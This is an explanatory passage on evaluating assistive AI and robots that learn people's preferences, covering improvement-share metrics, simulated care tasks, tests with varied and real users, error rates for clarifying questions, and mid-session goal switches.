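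Even honest choices may not reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values X at 0.6 and Z at 0.4, and another values Y at 0.6 and Z at 0.4. Z has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person ever chooses it. One remedy is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. The designer can test for misreporting by having participants teach the robot alone and then in a group. If their demonstrations change in the group, the robot should not treat those demonstrations as direct evidence of what each person wants.

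### An evaluation procedure

An evaluation should start with two comparisons: the same person without an assistant, and the same person with an assistant that knows θ. The useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that the assistant achieves:

(reward with the assistant − reward alone) / (reward with an informed assistant − reward alone).

By this measure, advice gave the simulated managers in De Peuter and Kaski's inventory task 97% of the possible improvement. A negative share means people would do better without the assistant.

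*Assistax* (2025) is a set of simulated care tasks for robots. Preferences about force, speed and repeated contact make up 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step, and both the robot and the simulated person are given these preferences. A designer could train one robot with this information and another without it, then compare them.

Next, the designer should test the assistant with simulated people it wasn't trained with, including some who don't teach, some who make more mistakes and some who are still learning what they like. The results should report the worst score as well as the average, because an assistant can help most people while making one group worse off.

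The designer should then test the assistant with real people. Some should work towards assigned goals, so that the designer can measure reward, and others should bring their own goals, which may lie outside Θ. The designer should measure people's effort and sense of control as well as results, since users of shared-control robot arms have sometimes felt less in control with the faster system.

Evaluating when an assistant asks questions requires two error rates. A question is unneeded if the answer doesn't improve the result enough to justify asking. A question is missing if asking would have been justified but the assistant acted without doing so. With a simulated user, the designer can estimate both rates by running the conversation twice from the same point, once with the answer and once without it.

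The rates should be weighted by how often requests are unclear. If 100 of 1,000 requests were vague, the model that Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained to ask for clarification would ask about 91 of them and about 47 of the 900 complete ones, so about a third of its questions would be unnecessary. The model that was only prompted to ask would ask about 47 of the vague requests and 385 of the complete ones.

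Finally, tests should change the goal partway through a session. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) did this in conversations that began from 500 opening messages. The student's preference switched between a direct and an interactive style at a random turn from the second to the seventh, and the assistant could react only after the student's next reply. On average, it won 61% of comparisons with an assistant that always used the direct style, 68% with one that always used the interactive style and 56% with the untrained model. It won 43% against an assistant that knew about the switch in advance, so reacting one turn late reduced its performance relatively little.

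The designer should also record how many turns the assistant needs to recover and how much reward the person loses in the meantime. Another version of the test should switch to a goal outside Θ. The assistant can't recover by choosing another candidate, so it should lose confidence and ask for help.
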